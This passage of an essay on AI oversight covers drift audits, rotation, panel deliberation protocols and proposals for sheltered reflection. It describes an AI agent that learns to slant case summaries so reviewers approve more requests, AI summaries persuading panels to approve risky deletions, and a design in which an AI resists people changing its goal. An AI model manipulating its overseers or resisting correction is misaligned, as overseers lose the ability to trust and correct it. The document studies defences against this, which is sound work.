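Rotation can help detect drift as well as limit it. If AI gradually makes people more lenient, overseers in their second year should approve more of the same test cases than overseers in their first. With the model's original figures and two-year terms, the average shifts are 3.7 points in the first year and 7.7 in the second, a gap of 4 points.

Shorter terms make this gap harder to see. Under six-month terms, the difference between people in the first and second halves of their term is only 2 points. The gap also nearly disappears when influence acts quickly. With a *τ* of one month and two-year terms, the average overseer has shifted by 9.6 points, but first-year and second-year staff differ by only 0.8 points. Nor can this comparison detect any shift that recruits had before they started.

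Overseers ordinarily differ in how often they approve, which makes gaps between groups harder to detect. If their usual approval rates have a standard deviation of 6 points (again an invented figure), reliably detecting a 4-point gap takes about 35 people in each group, and a 2-point gap takes about 140, even before allowing for inconsistent verdicts. Testing everyone on their first day and again later, as in a snapshot audit, removes these stable differences from the comparison.

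Veterans may also differ from newcomers because they have learned the job. Suppose newcomers approve 64% of the test cases and veterans 71%. Veterans may approve more partly because they have learned that certain odd-looking programs are safe. If the organisation has a similar team that reviews only human work, and its veterans' approval rate is 3 percentage points higher than its newcomers', experience plausibly explains 3 of the 7 points. The other 4 would be the effect of working with AI, including anything useful that overseers have learned from it.

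Newcomers may find more faults than veterans because they pay closer attention. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied restaurant inspections in Florida and found that a new inspector reported 13 to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on their second visit, after adjusting for how strict each inspector was. They think the likely reason is that inspectors pay closer attention on a first visit. This is good evidence for rotating inspectors, but it also means that veteran overseers can report fewer faults than new ones without having changed their standards. To test for this, an auditor could move some veterans to an unfamiliar AI system for a week. If they then find as many faults as newcomers do, their attention had probably slipped on the familiar system. The NRC already has its resident inspectors spend at least a week a year at another site "to enhance objectivity".

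When some kinds of overseers leave more often than others, those who remain can differ from new recruits even if nobody's judgment has changed. Suppose ten overseers approve 60% of cases and ten approve 70%, so the average is 65%. Within a year, six of the stricter ones resign in frustration with the AI. The 14 who remain approve 67.1% on average, so comparing them with a new intake like the original one would suggest a drift of 2.1 points. Comparing them with their own first-day tests would reveal the error, since the same 14 people approved 67.1% then too.

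Departures can also hide real drift, for instance if the most lenient overseers are promoted out of the team. Fixed terms reduce both problems only if most people complete them, and the nuclear inspectors of the 1990s often did not. Giving early leavers a final test would reduce the error, as it would with a reference group.

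## Rules for group deliberation that limit persuasion and groupthink

Rotation limits how long each overseer works with an AI, but overseers also influence one another while they serve. If an AI's summary convinces a respected reviewer that a risky deletion is safe, that reviewer can convince the rest of the panel in one meeting, and a junior colleague who noticed a fault in the summary may say nothing. A deliberation protocol is meant to let good arguments spread through a group while reducing the effect of rank, confidence and the wish to agree.

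### The steps of a protocol

For a panel that reviews an AI agent's requests, the rules could be:

1. Each member judges the case alone and writes down a verdict, a confidence level and reasons. Otherwise, people who speak late may adjust to what they have heard, and nobody learns what they thought before.
2. A moderator circulates the verdicts and reasons without names, so that members respond to an argument without knowing how senior its author is.
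3. Members ask questions, starting with what the request means. Some disagreements are only misreadings.
4. Somebody argues against the leading view, preferably a member who really disagrees with it. This stops the group from settling on an answer just because nobody objected.
5. Each member judges the case again in private. People who have changed their minds can say so, and people who merely felt outnumbered can keep their verdict without having to defend it.
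6. The organisation combines the second verdicts by a rule it fixed in advance, such as a majority vote. Nobody has to give in for the sake of unity, and the chair can't decide what the meeting "really" concluded.
7. An auditor, who can see the names, records who moved, in which direction and why.

In a hypothetical case, 5 of 12 members approve a request before discussion and 9 approve it afterward. The record shows that all four members who changed their votes gave the same reason, which came from the AI's summary, so the auditor can check whether it is correct. If the group had recorded only the final vote, the approval would have looked like nine independent opinions.

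### What independent judgments are worth

When people judge separately, their errors partly cancel out, but only if they make different errors. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of *ρ*, a panel of *n* people is worth this many independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The divisor is the same as the clustering correction in a drift audit. Twelve people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 12 / 4.3, or about 2.8, independent judges. A hundred such people are equivalent to about 3.26, and no panel with this correlation can exceed 1 / 0.3, or about 3.33.

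As in a drift audit, adding people can't remove a shared bias. In an invented example, overseers score risks from 0 to 100 with a typical random error of 10 points, and an AI's reassuring tone has lowered all their scores by 5. The average of twelve overseers will typically be off by 5.8 points if their random errors are independent, and by 7.8 if those errors have a correlation of 0.3. With that correlation, the average of a thousand overseers would still typically be off by 7.4.

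People who talk to each other tend to end up with similar views, which seems to be a drawback of discussion given this arithmetic. But discussion can also correct errors that averaging leaves in place, for instance when only one member knows an important fact.

### Groupthink and conformity

Groupthink is the best-known theory of how group decisions go wrong. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis blamed several policy disasters, including the failed US-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, on groups that valued unity too highly to voice and examine their doubts. Writers soon applied the idea to Watergate and many other failures. But according to Montgomery College's *Groupthink*, fewer than two dozen studies examined the phenomenon itself between 1972 and 1998.

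Those studies gave the theory only weak support. Esser (1998), in *Groupthink*, cites a 1990 review in which most studies confirmed only part of the theory, and Aldag and Fuller object that Janis generalised from a small and restricted sample. Janis's strict test required nearly all the symptoms to appear together with their supposed causes. According to The Psychologist, there is no evidence that the symptoms occur together or that close-knit groups produce them. An organisation therefore has little reason to break up a panel just because its members get on well.

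Conformity, one ingredient of the theory, is much better supported. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, in which people gave an obviously false answer after seeing everyone else give it. In a 1955 replication, Deutsch and Gerard found that people also conformed when they exchanged answers anonymously, but less than when they could see each other.

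Anonymity therefore helps but does not solve the problem. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports substantial social influence in an anonymous experiment, even on purely logical questions. A group's eventual accuracy depended strongly on how likely people were to answer confidently but wrongly. Most of the learning occurred among people who had admitted they were undecided. A persuasive but false AI summary could make an ordinary case tricky in the same way. Letting members give "undecided" as a first verdict would at least show how many are open to an argument.

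### When social influence helps and when it harms

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich worked in groups of 12. They answered each question five times, estimating figures such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Between rounds they saw everyone's estimates, the group average or nothing. Students who received information about others' estimates gave more similar answers and became more confident, but their combined estimate did not significantly improve, so their closer agreement was not a sign of greater accuracy.

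Lorenz and colleagues explain why variety matters with an identity called the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

If the true value is 100 and two people estimate 80 and 140, their average is 110. The identity is then 100 = 1,000 − 900, where 100 is the squared error of the average, 1,000 is the mean squared error of the individual estimates, and 900 is their variance. If the two people move to 100 and 120, it becomes 100 = 200 − 100. The average is still 110, but each person is closer to the truth. Becker uses the same reasoning to argue that a loss of variety isn't harmful in itself, and cites a reanalysis showing that the students in Zurich had individually become more accurate.

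Becker also ran a larger experiment online, with 1,360 people. Some networks of 40 gave everyone the same number of contacts, while others gave one person far more than the rest. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar, then revised their answers twice after seeing the average estimate of their contacts. In the equal networks, individual error fell by 23% and the error of the group's average by 10%. Becker attributes this to people who were already accurate revising their answers less, and so pulling the others towards them.

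In networks with a central person, the group moved towards that person's first estimate. The error of the group's average fell by 43% when this moved the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it moved the group away. People who revised their answers without seeing anyone else's did not improve their group's average.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people, including those of Lorenz and Becker. They found that when a few first estimates are extremely high, they distort a plain average, and a group can do better if some members have more influence than others. Yes-or-no verdicts can't be extreme in this way, so the finding gives an oversight panel little reason to let one member dominate.

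Exchanging reasons may improve judgment more than exchanging numbers. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, let groups of 8 to 10 students discuss each question online for 90 seconds between two private estimates. The second estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, while students who worked alone improved on none. Group members also saw one another's estimates, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the reasons.

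Evidence also supports using several small groups instead of one large one. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a live event to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then had them agree on answers in groups of five. The average of just four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first estimates. Discussion brought estimates closer together within each group but moved the groups further apart. Averaging the revised estimates of people from different groups gave 26% less error than averaging those of whole groups. An organisation with twelve overseers could use three panels of four and keep the panels from conferring with one another until all have recorded their verdicts.

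Navajas and colleagues relate the growing distance between groups to group polarisation, the tendency of a group to reach a more extreme position than its members' average first view. In a panel that already leans towards approval, polarisation could produce drift even if no AI had tried to persuade anyone. But George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* describes an experiment in which politically like-minded groups became more accurate and less polarised after their members exchanged answers. Becker, who worked on the experiment, notes that the participants were motivated to be accurate, and that groups who want to stir up controversy may behave differently. Moderation may also weaken polarisation, for example if the moderator asks people at both ends of the range of views for their reasons.

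All these experiments used questions whose answers researchers could look up. They are good evidence that discussion can help a panel establish whether a program deletes customer records, but much weaker evidence that it helps people decide which risks are acceptable.

### Delphi and IDEA

The oldest complete protocol of this kind is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the mid-twentieth century. Members first answer alone. A moderator then shares everyone's answers and reasons anonymously, and members revise their answers. The rounds continue until the group agrees, and the result is usually the average or median answer.

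Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviewed the evidence. Delphi groups did better than simply combining separate individuals' answers in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. They had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, so an organisation can probably adapt the details to its own work.

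One detail worth changing is the pursuit of agreement, because it puts pressure on the last people who disagree. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) doesn't require consensus. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, used it to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish:

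1. Seventy-six people researched the questions on their own. For each one they gave a lower limit, an upper limit, a best estimate and their confidence that the truth lay between the limits.
2. The researchers divided them at random into eight groups and sent each group an anonymous graph of its estimates. For ten days, members sent comments to a facilitator, who circulated them daily.
3. The 58 people who were still taking part gave a second private estimate, or confirmed their first.
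4. The researchers averaged the estimates in each group.

One participant had predicted 60 starfish per survey tow, realised during the discussion that this was a mistake, and changed it to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. The table shows the results for the 13 predictions that the researchers could check. On their error scale, 0 is perfect and about 0.3 is the worst possible score.

| Measure | First round | Second round |
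|---|---|---|
| Error of the median person | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Error of the median group | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| True values that fell within the median group's 80% range | 69% | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from averaging, which requires no discussion, and the second round added a smaller gain. Participants typically changed only three of their best estimates, and about two-thirds of those changes were improvements. Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of groupthink, but they had no comparison group that revised its answers without discussion. Some of the second-round gain may therefore have come from seeing the questions again, although a second attempt did not help the students who worked alone in Gürçay and colleagues' experiment.

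Neither experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who would be accurate, which is another reason to hide seniority during a discussion. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) reports that IDEA also compared favourably, in forecasting political events, with a simple average of forecasts and with a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes.

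### Real and assigned dissent

Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the leading view. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants decided how much compensation to award in a legal case. They read arguments that seemed to come from other participants but that the researchers had written in advance. Some read a dissenter's arguments for a high award as sincere. Others read the same arguments but learned that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate. Any difference in thinking between these two groups therefore had to come from whether they believed the dissent was real.

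*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports an experiment in which groups produced more and better solutions with a sincere dissenter than with a devil's advocate. It also reports that in an earlier comparison, a devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of more support for what they already believed. In a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending, and that a sincere dissenter can help even when mistaken, because one challenge to a unanimous majority frees others to disagree.

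A moderator can use the private first verdicts to see which members really disagree, and ask them to expand on their reasons in writing without revealing their names. If nobody disagrees, an assigned critic can still look for missing facts, but the organisation shouldn't count this as a test that the majority view has passed. An AI that argues the opposite side on request is also a devil's advocate, and overseers may discount its arguments for the same reason.

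### Growing confidence in an AI's wrong answers

The rules so far guard against pressure from other people, but they may do less when members believe an AI knows more than they do. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Confirmation Bias* with 106 freelancers, who worked alone on 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then saw GPT-4's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was right most of the time.

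Half of the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. The lists did not help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Experts later examined the lists for the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a lay person towards the right answer.

In both halves of the experiment, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong, though wrong answers gained less confidence than right ones. Many people who found no contrary evidence took that as confirmation. One participant who ended up trusting a wrong answer explained that nothing in the research had "specifically disputed" it.

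These people had recorded a private judgment before they saw the AI's answer, as in the first step of a deliberation protocol. This step did not prevent the effect. It may have reduced it, but everyone completed the step, so there was no comparison group to show whether it did. Recording a first judgment probably gives little protection to people who know too little about the subject to trust their own judgment.

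In a preliminary experiment, 192 people questioned a language model before answering. Those who had first read its arguments for both possible answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. The longer version of *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the two-sided arguments improved accuracy on questions where the model was wrong. Two-sided arguments may therefore be worth including in a protocol, even though people who read them did no better than the model.

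Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with AI help had outperformed both unaided people and the AI. On factual questions, people who exchanged more messages with the AI were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and deferring to the AI when you don't. That strategy raises scores without anyone detecting the AI's mistakes, so it provides little oversight.

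The participants were laypeople using an old model, so experts with current models may behave differently. A more accurate AI makes fewer errors, but it also gives people less reason to doubt any one answer.

### When every member consults the same model

A panel whose members all consult the same model resembles Becker's centralised networks, with the AI in the central person's place. Hiding members' names doesn't reduce the AI's influence. Twelve people can submit differently worded reasons that all come from one AI summary, and the panel will mistake the repetition for independent agreement. Dividing the panel into separate groups doesn't help much either if every group starts from that summary.

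Voting can make the problem worse. Suppose an AI wrongly states that a backup of some customer records exists, and any member who believes this will approve deleting them (all figures are invented). If each member has an 80% chance of believing it, a single reviewer makes the wrong decision 80% of the time, a five-member panel voting by majority 94% of the time, and an eleven-member panel 99% of the time. If each member has only a 40% chance of believing it, the error rate falls from 40% for one reviewer to 32% for five and 25% for eleven. A larger panel therefore helps only when a false claim is likely to persuade fewer than half of its members.

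An organisation can change the protocol without isolating the panel from AI for long periods. For example, members can give one private verdict before they see any AI output, another after they see it and a third after the discussion. Suppose approvals rise from 60% to 68% after members see the output, then to 71% after the discussion. Most of the increase came before members spoke to each other, though some of the last three percentage points may still be AI influence that spread through colleagues.

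The organisation can also draw lots in each case to decide which members see the AI's help, then compare the two groups' judgments before the panel talks. This takes little effort and keeps some members' judgments free of that output's influence. Members who use AI can mark which of their reasons came from it, so that the moderator can list a repeated claim once and ask somebody to check it. Giving members different models would make their errors less correlated, but only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

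An AI can also do the moderator's work. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024, uses members' written opinions to draft statements the group might agree on, then revises the leading statement after members criticise it. In experiments, participants in Britain tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. A mediator like this has no rank or career to protect, and it could make anonymous discussion much cheaper to run.

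For an oversight panel, though, less division is hard to interpret. The members may have found a position that takes everyone's reasons into account, or they may all have moved towards the wording the AI chose. If the mediator is the system under review, or a closely related model, its summary could also underrepresent objections to that system. The moderator can limit this risk by circulating members' original comments with the summary.

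An auditor could test for such influence by having a human mediator and an AI mediator each summarise the same opinions. Each member would receive one summary at random and then give their second private verdict. If the verdicts of the two groups differ by more than the noise floor, the choice of mediator has affected the panel's judgment. If they don't, both summaries may still have the same slant, especially if the human mediator also used AI.

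## Deliberation sheltered from AI influence and competition

A deliberation protocol controls what happens in a meeting, but members may arrive with opinions they picked up from an AI the week before, or feel rushed because a rival company is about to release its product. Several proposals would protect the whole setting in which people think, including what information reaches them, whom they talk to and how much time they have. Most concern how humanity should work out its values, and nobody appears to have tried them on AI overseers. A panel of overseers that tried to shelter itself would face many of the same difficulties on a smaller scale.

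### A hypothetical person with ample time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term indirect normativity for giving an AI a way of finding out what is valuable, instead of a list of values. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define such a goal precisely:

1. Start with a model of a real person's brain that is detailed enough to determine how that person would respond to anything.
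2. Place the model in a controlled hypothetical environment, with powerful computers and as much time as the person wants.
3. Let the person think and eventually state how good each possible outcome would be.
4. Make that statement the AI's goal.

Nobody has to run this process, because the AI can act on its best guess about the result. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano defines the utility of a world, *U*(*w*), as how good he would judge it to be after idealised reflection. The AI then maximises the expected value of *U*(*w*). Suppose the AI estimates a 90% chance that he would score a plan at +10 and a 10% chance that he would score it at −200 (invented figures). The expected score is 9 − 20 = −11, so the AI does not carry out the plan.

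Like the counterfactual designs for reward learning, this goal gives the AI no reason to change its users' opinions. But the protection begins only when somebody records the model. If the person has already absorbed an AI's standards, long reflection might correct those standards or build on them.

Christiano considered this the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, but not an adequate solution. The person might become strange after a very long time in an artificial setting. They might also work out that they are probably in a simulation and behave differently, or favour their hypothetical self over the real one.

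### Dai's idealised humans

In Dai's 2018 proposal, the hypothetical idealised human might be a computer emulation of someone's whole brain, living with others in a familiar, supportive virtual world where no powerful outsider can manipulate them. The AI's ultimate goal is defined in terms of the values this group would settle on after reflection.

Working out the idealised group's values would at first take far too much computing power, so Dai suggested a hybrid in which the designers tell the AI that learning from actual people is a good way to serve its ultimate goal for now. If those people become corrupted, the AI may by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out the idealised group's values directly.

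Rohin Shah first understood this to mean that the AI would switch once real people began to contradict one another. Dai replied that it should start as early as it can, because real people might all be corrupted in the same direction. The design therefore has an advantage over comparing living people with one another, which can't reveal shared drift. But Dai also wanted the AI to resist any attempt by real people to change its ultimate goal, so nobody could correct the mistake if the designers had described the idealised group wrongly. The design gives up much of human oversight in order to protect human values.

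Shah's main objection was that people who are in a situation often judge it better than people who reason about it from afar. The example was the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique but quickly changed his mind after agreeing to undergo it. Christiano answered that idealised people can choose to have any experience they think would improve their views, without the limits that technology and competition place on real people. Dai added that they can wait until they have found a safe way to have the experience.

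Shah accepted this, but had previously thought the aim was to keep people away from corrupting experiences altogether. A remaining doubt was that an idealised person might sensibly refuse to be waterboarded, even if the experience mattered for a decision about people outside.

Shah still hoped to avoid much of the problem by training the people who supervise AI. Dai asked whether giving a few supervisors so much power would itself corrupt them. Christiano pointed out that supervisors can help teach an AI how to reason, but can't replace the users whose wishes it is supposed to serve. This limit applies however well an organisation shelters its supervisors.

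### Choosing experiences without knowing their effects

Christiano's reply addresses the objection that sheltered people are ignorant, but it assumes that they can tell which experiences will improve their judgment. Hitchens presumably knew that waterboarding was very unpleasant before he tried it, and he still learned something from it. A description can therefore leave out what matters most about an experience, including a harmful one.

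Lukas Gloor, commenting on *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (Larks, 2022), lists ways reflection could go wrong. People might discover a sweet so delicious that they give up all their other values to eat more of it, while feeling that they have been convinced of a moral view. The order in which people meet ideas could also affect their conclusions, as could the words an AI assistant chooses, even if it is meant to be neutral.

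Having plenty of time doesn't help if every new experience carries a hidden risk. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of corrupting the deliberators without their noticing (all figures here are invented). Their chance of remaining uncorrupted after 100 experiences is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A check that catches nine out of ten corruptions raises that chance to about 90%, but it falls back to 37% after 1,000 experiences, so the deliberators need to keep getting better at spotting danger.

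In a simulation, one copy of a person could try an experience while another stays behind, then questions the first and decides whether to follow. The second copy works like a reference group. It would easily see that something had gone wrong with a copy who now cared only about sweets. It would have more trouble judging one who came back calm, articulate and convinced of a new moral theory, because learning and corruption can produce the same report. Listening to that report also exposes the second copy to the first one's influence. Christiano's reply therefore works for experiences whose harm is obvious to someone who hasn't had them, but not for subtler ones.

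A panel can expose its members to an AI's argument in stages. If an AI has produced an unusually persuasive case for loosening a safety rule, two members of a ten-person panel could read it first and answer the others' written questions. The remaining eight could then decide whether to read it themselves.

### The last judge

Another safeguard is to check the result of deliberation without intervening in the deliberation itself. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act where those wishes agree. Before its makers launched it irreversibly, a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, might review the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. Yudkowsky was not sure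 such a judge would be necessary.

The judge can't ask for changes, because doing so would impose the judge's own values on everyone. Yudkowsky lets the programmers shut the system off but not steer it. They could still steer the outcome if they could keep trying new designs until they liked the result, so he would allow about three tries. That gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future, while sixteen tries would give them 4 bits.

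Repeated submissions also make a wrong approval more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a final reviewer wrongly approves a dangerous system 5% of the time, and a developer submits 20 slightly different versions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An organisation with a final reviewer should therefore limit resubmissions and record every refusal.

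The judge should catch gross failures, such as an AI planning to fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces because its makers had trained it to make people smile. Moral dilemmas are harder to judge. Yudkowsky imagines a future that follows infants' own extrapolated wishes so literally that they never grow into ordinary humans. The judge sees the grieving parents, reads a learned philosophical justification and has to decide whether to stop everything. Yudkowsky did not expect to get ten out of ten such questions right.

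Future shock could also make the judge reject real improvements. Yudkowsky asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. Abolitionists might have welcomed the end of slavery, but most would have found marriage between black and white people disgusting. Some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to such marriages. Even a very good future would probably include something that would horrify people today.

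A veto can be worth having even if it often rejects improvements. As an invented example, suppose 80 of 100 proposed futures are good and 20 are bad, and a judge rejects 90% of the bad ones and, out of shock, 40% of the good ones. The judge approves 48 good futures and 2 bad ones, so the share of bad futures falls from 20% to 4%. But 32 of the 50 rejections are mistakes. That may be acceptable when approval is irreversible and a refusal only means more work, but it is less acceptable if people suffer while they wait.

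Hearing the reasons for a shocking result might prevent some of these mistakes, but it would also give the AI a chance to persuade the judge. Limiting the judge to a yes or no answer restricts their power but doesn't protect them from what they see. A judge could first record a verdict on the predicted events alone, then read the arguments and give a second verdict.

*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* discusses a version in which the veto belongs to a modelled, idealised person instead of a living one. The veto might fail, or reckless people might remove it. Sensible people might disable it after several refusals because they think it is faulty and fear that a rival will launch something worse. Even a working veto could miss a flaw if the model of the judge and the AI's goal depend on the same mistaken assumption about human minds. A living judge is less likely to share the model's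 flaws, but more likely to suffer from future shock.

### Separating deliberation from competition

Fear of a rival could distort the earlier deliberation as well as the veto. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano argues that people's conclusions about what they want shouldn't depend on which ideas or AI systems are best at winning. One way to achieve this is to pause competition while people think, but everyone would have to stop fighting and give up any economic growth that could bring an advantage later.

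Christiano prefers to let the competition continue, with people delegating it to AI systems that would earn money for them and keep them safe while they thought at their own pace. Once people had decided what they wanted, they would tell the systems how to use the resources. This requires AI systems that people can already trust, and part of an overseer's job is to establish whether they can. The proposal therefore can't protect the first overseers, who have to judge the systems before anyone can safely delegate to them.

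Persuasion is also hard to separate from deliberation, because people need to hear one another's arguments and each person has a reason to select and slant the ones they share. Two groups could deliberate separately for a long time, but then they couldn't learn from each other, and one might come back intending to manipulate the other. An agreement not to manipulate each other would be hard to define. Christiano expects the result to be messy and doesn't think full separation is possible.

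Competition can also do some good, because a community with bad habits of reasoning normally loses influence to communities with more accurate beliefs. Separation would remove that penalty. In the comments, Christiano discusses a more pessimistic view, that nearly everyone's deliberation eventually goes wrong and only competition makes progress possible. He sees little evidence that societies get permanently stuck in this way.

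An organisation can shelter its overseers from competition to a modest extent by keeping launch dates and sales figures from them and paying them the same whatever they decide. It can replace the useful part of competition with facts, for example by regularly telling overseers which of the actions they approved later caused damage.

### The long reflection

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed sheltering all of humanity's deliberation. In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he describes a "long reflection" that would begin once people had reduced the risk of extinction almost to zero. Perhaps ten billion people would then spend 10,000 years or more working out what is valuable before they did anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. AI could supply arguments and new experiences, but people would make the decisions, at least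 at first.

MacAskill's main reason is that even careful thinkers have made terrible moral mistakes. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. A delay of 10,000 years would be a small loss compared with the billions of years that might follow.

In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), Hanson doubts that such a period could be either free or temporary. He points out that small local choices often add up within a few decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take far more control than preventing nuclear war, and he thinks it would amount to a world government. People might also come to see a static society as ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could make it last forever.

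Some readers replied in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* that an endless reflection would still be better than extinction, and that humanity coped with slow change for most of its history. Neither reply shows that people could keep the peace without coercion. Another reader objected that if AI transforms the world within a century or two, a reflection lasting many centuries may come too late to matter.

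Stocker (2020) asks whether moral philosophy can make progress in isolation, and whether there is one best future to discover. Larks suggests that the isolation itself could do harm because, as in Hanson's account of cultural drift, little would remain to correct a society that misunderstood the world. Ideas might spread because believing them is fun or signals something admirable, or because people who disagree are punished. If the economy also stopped growing, people could gain only at each other's expense, and many moral arguments would become attempts to gain resources.

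Larks's main evidence is that political conformity seems stronger in universities than in businesses, and that Japan made no great advance during its centuries of near-isolation. Both examples are weak, because universities differ from businesses in many other ways and Japan's isolation was not intended to improve its moral philosophy. Still, members of a conforming group would find it hard to recognise their own conformity. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people would converge if there is a correct moral view, but the Zurich students' estimates showed that agreement isn't proof of accuracy.

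MacAskill suggests keeping many different cultures and allowing people to move between them, which would give some evidence of where life is better. Larks objects that the same plan might cap the population of powerful countries, and so stop people from moving to the places they prefer. An organisation can use a simpler version by sheltering several small panels separately, so that if they all reach the same conclusion, pressure within one group can't explain it.

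### Sequestered juries

Courts have experience isolating people to protect their judgment. A judge can sequester a jury by housing its members together and controlling their news, calls and visitors, so that they decide only on what they hear in court. This can keep out press coverage, threats and the opinions of friends.

Sequestered jurors still hear from lawyers, whose job is to persuade them. Courts regulate that influence by letting both sides speak and excluding some kinds of evidence. Similarly, isolation can keep AI overseers away from chatbots and AI-written articles, but not from the outputs they have to judge. It also doesn't remove opinions they formed beforehand.

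Long isolation is also hard on people. In the 1995 murder trial of O. J. Simpson, the jury lived in a hotel for 265 days. The court dismissed ten jurors, and the final twelve deliberated for less than four hours. They may have found the case clear or wanted to go home, and we can't tell which from the verdict.

After one papal election took almost three years, Pope Gregory X deliberately made isolation uncomfortable. In 1274 he ordered that cardinals be locked in together and given less food the longer they took. This kind of seclusion keeps outsiders away but rewards quick agreement.

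An organisation could isolate a panel for two or three days before a major decision, with the AI's outputs on paper and human specialists available to answer questions. It should decide in advance how long the panel will stay and collect the verdicts privately, so that members can't leave early by agreeing.

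## Telling corruption from learning

An audit with a reference group can show that AI has changed an overseer's judgments, but not whether the new judgments are better. An overseer who has learned something and one whom an AI has misled can produce exactly the same results.

### Two histories of one change

Suppose an AI agent helps customers who are locked out of their accounts. When a customer's proof of identity is incomplete, the agent asks a reviewer for permission to restore access. The reviewer's mistakes can keep honest people from their money or let thieves in. In January, the reviewer approves 40 of 100 doubtful test cases. By July, after reading the agent's case summaries throughout that time, the reviewer approves 55, while a reference group still approves 40 (all figures for this case are invented).

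In the benign history, the summaries contained a fair sample of the outcomes of earlier decisions. The reviewer read about thefts, but also about people who missed a rent payment because somebody had refused them access. The reviewer had rarely thought about those people, and concluded that the old standard was too strict.

In the corrupt history, the agent scored better in training when reviewers approved its requests. It learned to tell true stories about customers harmed by refusals and to leave out customers whose accounts thieves had emptied.

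In both histories, the reviewer writes down the same reason, that refusals hurt people too, and can still quote the official fraud rate. The same verdicts flip, and they stay flipped when the reviewer works without AI. A snapshot, a reference group and separate questions about the facts would all give the same results for both histories. Philosophers might not agree that the second agent manipulated anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several competing definitions and raises the worry that someone can manipulate people by choosing which accurate information to include.

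The developer still has to decide what to do with the July verdicts. Keswani and colleagues point out that the right response depends on why a person's preferences changed. If the change is legitimate, the developer can give the latest choices more weight in training. If the person is merely inconsistent, the developer needs methods that tolerate noise. Some illegitimate changes may be best ignored.

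Overseers sometimes have to change their views, so not every change should be treated as corruption. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, argues that people can't start life with a view on everything they will meet, so a truly new situation forces them to form or refine a value. Someone who thinks honesty means not saying false things may later decide that it also rules out misleading people with true ones. An overseer who reviews an AI agent's first purchases may also need to form or refine a value. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* therefore argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate change.

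Nobody has found a formal rule that prevents undesirable influence without making the AI too cautious. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of what it would mean for an AI to serve people whose preferences change, and each fails in at least one of these ways.

### A benchmark from deliberative polls

One way around the problem is to compare an AI's influence with that of a process people already trust, such as deliberative polling. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this method in the 1980s. A random sample of citizens rate a set of policy proposals, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. Then they rate the proposals again.

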